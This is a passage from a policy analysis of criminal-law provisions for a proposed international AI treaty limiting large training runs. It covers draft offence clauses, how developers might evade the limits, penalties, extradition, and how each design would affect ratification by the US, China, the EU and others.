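> 2. Training runs by one developer, or by developers acting together, count as one run if a later run starts from the weights of an earlier one or if they merge the resulting models.
>
> 3. Each crime shall carry a maximum prison term of at least four years. Each state party shall also impose effective penalties on companies, whether criminal or not.
>
> 4. Paragraph 1 applies only to runs begun and declarations filed at least 90 days after the state party publishes the limit in its law.
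>
> 5. Each state party shall report every year on the investigations and prosecutions it has opened, dropped and concluded.

The words "order, authorize or direct" cover the chief executive and the head of training but leave out most engineers. A state could still use its ordinary rules on accomplices to charge an engineer who knowingly helped. To cover investors or chip suppliers, the clause would have to name them. Requiring suppliers to report suspicious customers, as the British draft does, would be wiser, because a supplier who fears prison for a customer's crime has a reason not to look closely.

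If the crime requires knowledge, an executive might try to escape liability by arranging to know as little as possible. Many legal systems already treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out, and the treaty could expressly adopt that rule. It would then cover a chief executive who told the staff not to mention how the runs were connected, but not one who misread a chart.

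The second paragraph defeats the Norwegian scheme. It counts only runs by the same developer because people can already download large models. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the paragraph counted other people's runs, a student who adjusted that model on a laptop would start at five times the limit. The annex could include MIRI's separate cap on further training of such models.

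Developers could also evade the rule by using the first model to write training text for the second, because the second run would not start from the first one's weights. If the clause counted all such text, it would cover companies that use it in ordinary ways. The rule for which text counts belongs in the annex, which experts can revise more easily than a definition in a criminal statute.

Under the main defence, a person commits no crime if they have written permission, or a written ruling from the regulator that they did not need it. MIRI's draft would let the technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, among other things. If developers obtain the exception in advance, a jury does not have to decide whether a project was really safety research. The treaty should also oblige states to protect people who promptly report an accidental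 overshoot.

The four-year figure is useful because the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which has more than 190 parties, defines a "serious crime" as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. If three or more people commit such a crime together for material gain, and it has a cross-border element, the parties must help one another with evidence and extradition. The managers of an AI company who planned a banned run across data centers in two countries might well fit that description, in which case some of the cooperation in the broad design would come without a new extradition clause. But defence lawyers would certainly contest this, because companies planning a product are an unusual sort of organized criminal group.

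The treaty needs a later deadline for criminal laws than for regulation. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to count their large chip clusters and file a register. That is plausible for an inventory, but experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests it is far too short for passing a criminal law. Licensing rules and inspections could therefore start at once, with criminal liability following within, say, two years.

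Under MIRI's draft, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report it to the technical body and halt it. If states also reported their prosecutions, the technical body could compare them with the halted runs. A state with six halted runs and no investigations would have to explain why. In the case of the Norwegian laboratory, the other members would learn within a year whether Norway had charged anyone.

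A model law would save legislatures time and make double criminality easier to establish. VERTIC, a nonprofit in London, has long offered sample laws and drafting help to states implementing weapons treaties. Similar help with an AI treaty should go first to countries with many chips or plans for large data centers. A country with no chip cluster above the treaty's size limit could pass the five paragraphs above with few changes and leave the complicated licensing rules for later.

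### What each design would cost in ratifications

A treaty that let each state choose its own penalties would be the easiest to join. A government could ratify first and debate penalties at home afterwards. In the United States, Congress would still have to act, because no current federal statute clearly lets an agency cap the size of a private training run.

The British government might accept open choice and refuse the broad crime. It opposed the superintelligence bill. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that it also resisted a proposal, which the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026, to make developing or supplying certain harmful chatbots a crime, because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. But that Act already makes it a crime for companies to give the regulator false information, and senior managers can go to prison for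 failing to prevent it. The government would therefore probably readily accept the false-declaration half of the narrow crime, whatever it thought of the other half.

A duty to impose criminal penalties could slow ratification in the EU. The EU could join the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name, but its powers over criminal law are more limited, so national parliaments would probably have to approve a treaty that required prison terms. If the treaty let states choose their sanctions, or required only administrative ones, the EU might be able to join much faster.

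Criminal law is not the harder option in every federal state. Canada's federal parliament makes criminal law for the whole country but cannot regulate provincial matters merely because a treaty requires it. In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of the regulatory part of a federal law on assisted reproduction. Quebec, which brought the challenge, had not contested the law's outright bans on practices such as human cloning, which carry up to ten years in prison. A law that simply makes it a crime to train AI above a limit might therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge in Canada than a detailed licensing system.

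The broad crime faces more constitutional obstacles than the other designs. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing German citizens except to EU member states and international courts, and Chinese law bars extraditing Chinese citizens altogether. Both countries could prosecute their citizens at home instead, but the United States and China would then have to trust each other's courts to try their own executives. Drafters could reduce the constitutional obstacles by allowing states to make reservations. The United States made one when it joined the convention on organized crime, to preserve the division of powers between federal and state criminal law.

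When comparing the designs, which states would ratify matters more than how many. The treaty might work almost as well if 60 states without advanced chips stayed out because they disliked the extradition clause, provided that nobody sold them chips. It would fail if the United States or China stayed out, however many others joined. The broad crime would meet the most resistance from these two governments, because their executives and officials would be the most likely to face arrest abroad.

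### Requiring the narrow crime first

The treaty could keep reluctant states by putting the narrow crime in the main text and the broad crime in an optional protocol, a separate treaty that members can choose whether to join. Nuclear test bans developed in stages, and Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests because other states had difficulty detecting them. An AI treaty could likewise begin with large training runs and declarations, which inspectors can check, and leave small-scale research for later.

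Leaving the broad crime for later could mean a long wait, as the same history shows. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests in 1974, but that treaty entered into force only in 1990. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not entered into force. Adding the broad crime to the main treaty by amendment could also take many years. In 2005 the parties to a convention on protecting nuclear material agreed to add new crimes to it, but the amendment took effect only in 2016, once two-thirds of them had ratified it. A protocol could instead start with ten willing states.

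Optional protocols on criminal law can attract many members. More than 170 states have joined a 2000 protocol that obliges them to punish the sale and sexual exploitation of children, and to prosecute their own nationals if they refuse to extradite them. The United States joined it without joining the main treaty, the Convention on the Rights of the Child. But hardly any government defends the sale of children, whereas several want to lead in AI, so the states most useful to a fugitive would be the last to sign an AI protocol.

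It may therefore be better to make the broad crime apply by default and let states opt out. As a rough comparison, the Convention against Torture lets its committee investigate systematic torture in any member state that has not opted out, and fewer than 20 of more than 170 have done so. The committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have opted in, and about 70 have. The two procedures differ, so the default cannot explain the whole gap. But a government that opts out of prosecuting AI fugitives would at least have to do so publicly.

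Restricting access to chips would put more pressure on states than embarrassment. The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it since 2000. An AI treaty could go further by restricting trade with its own members. After a two-year grace period, it could end routine approval of chip transfers to members that had not enacted the narrow crime. Members that accepted the broad crime could get faster approval. If Singapore had opted out to attract foreign executives, its data centers would wait longer for chips than competitors in countries that had not.
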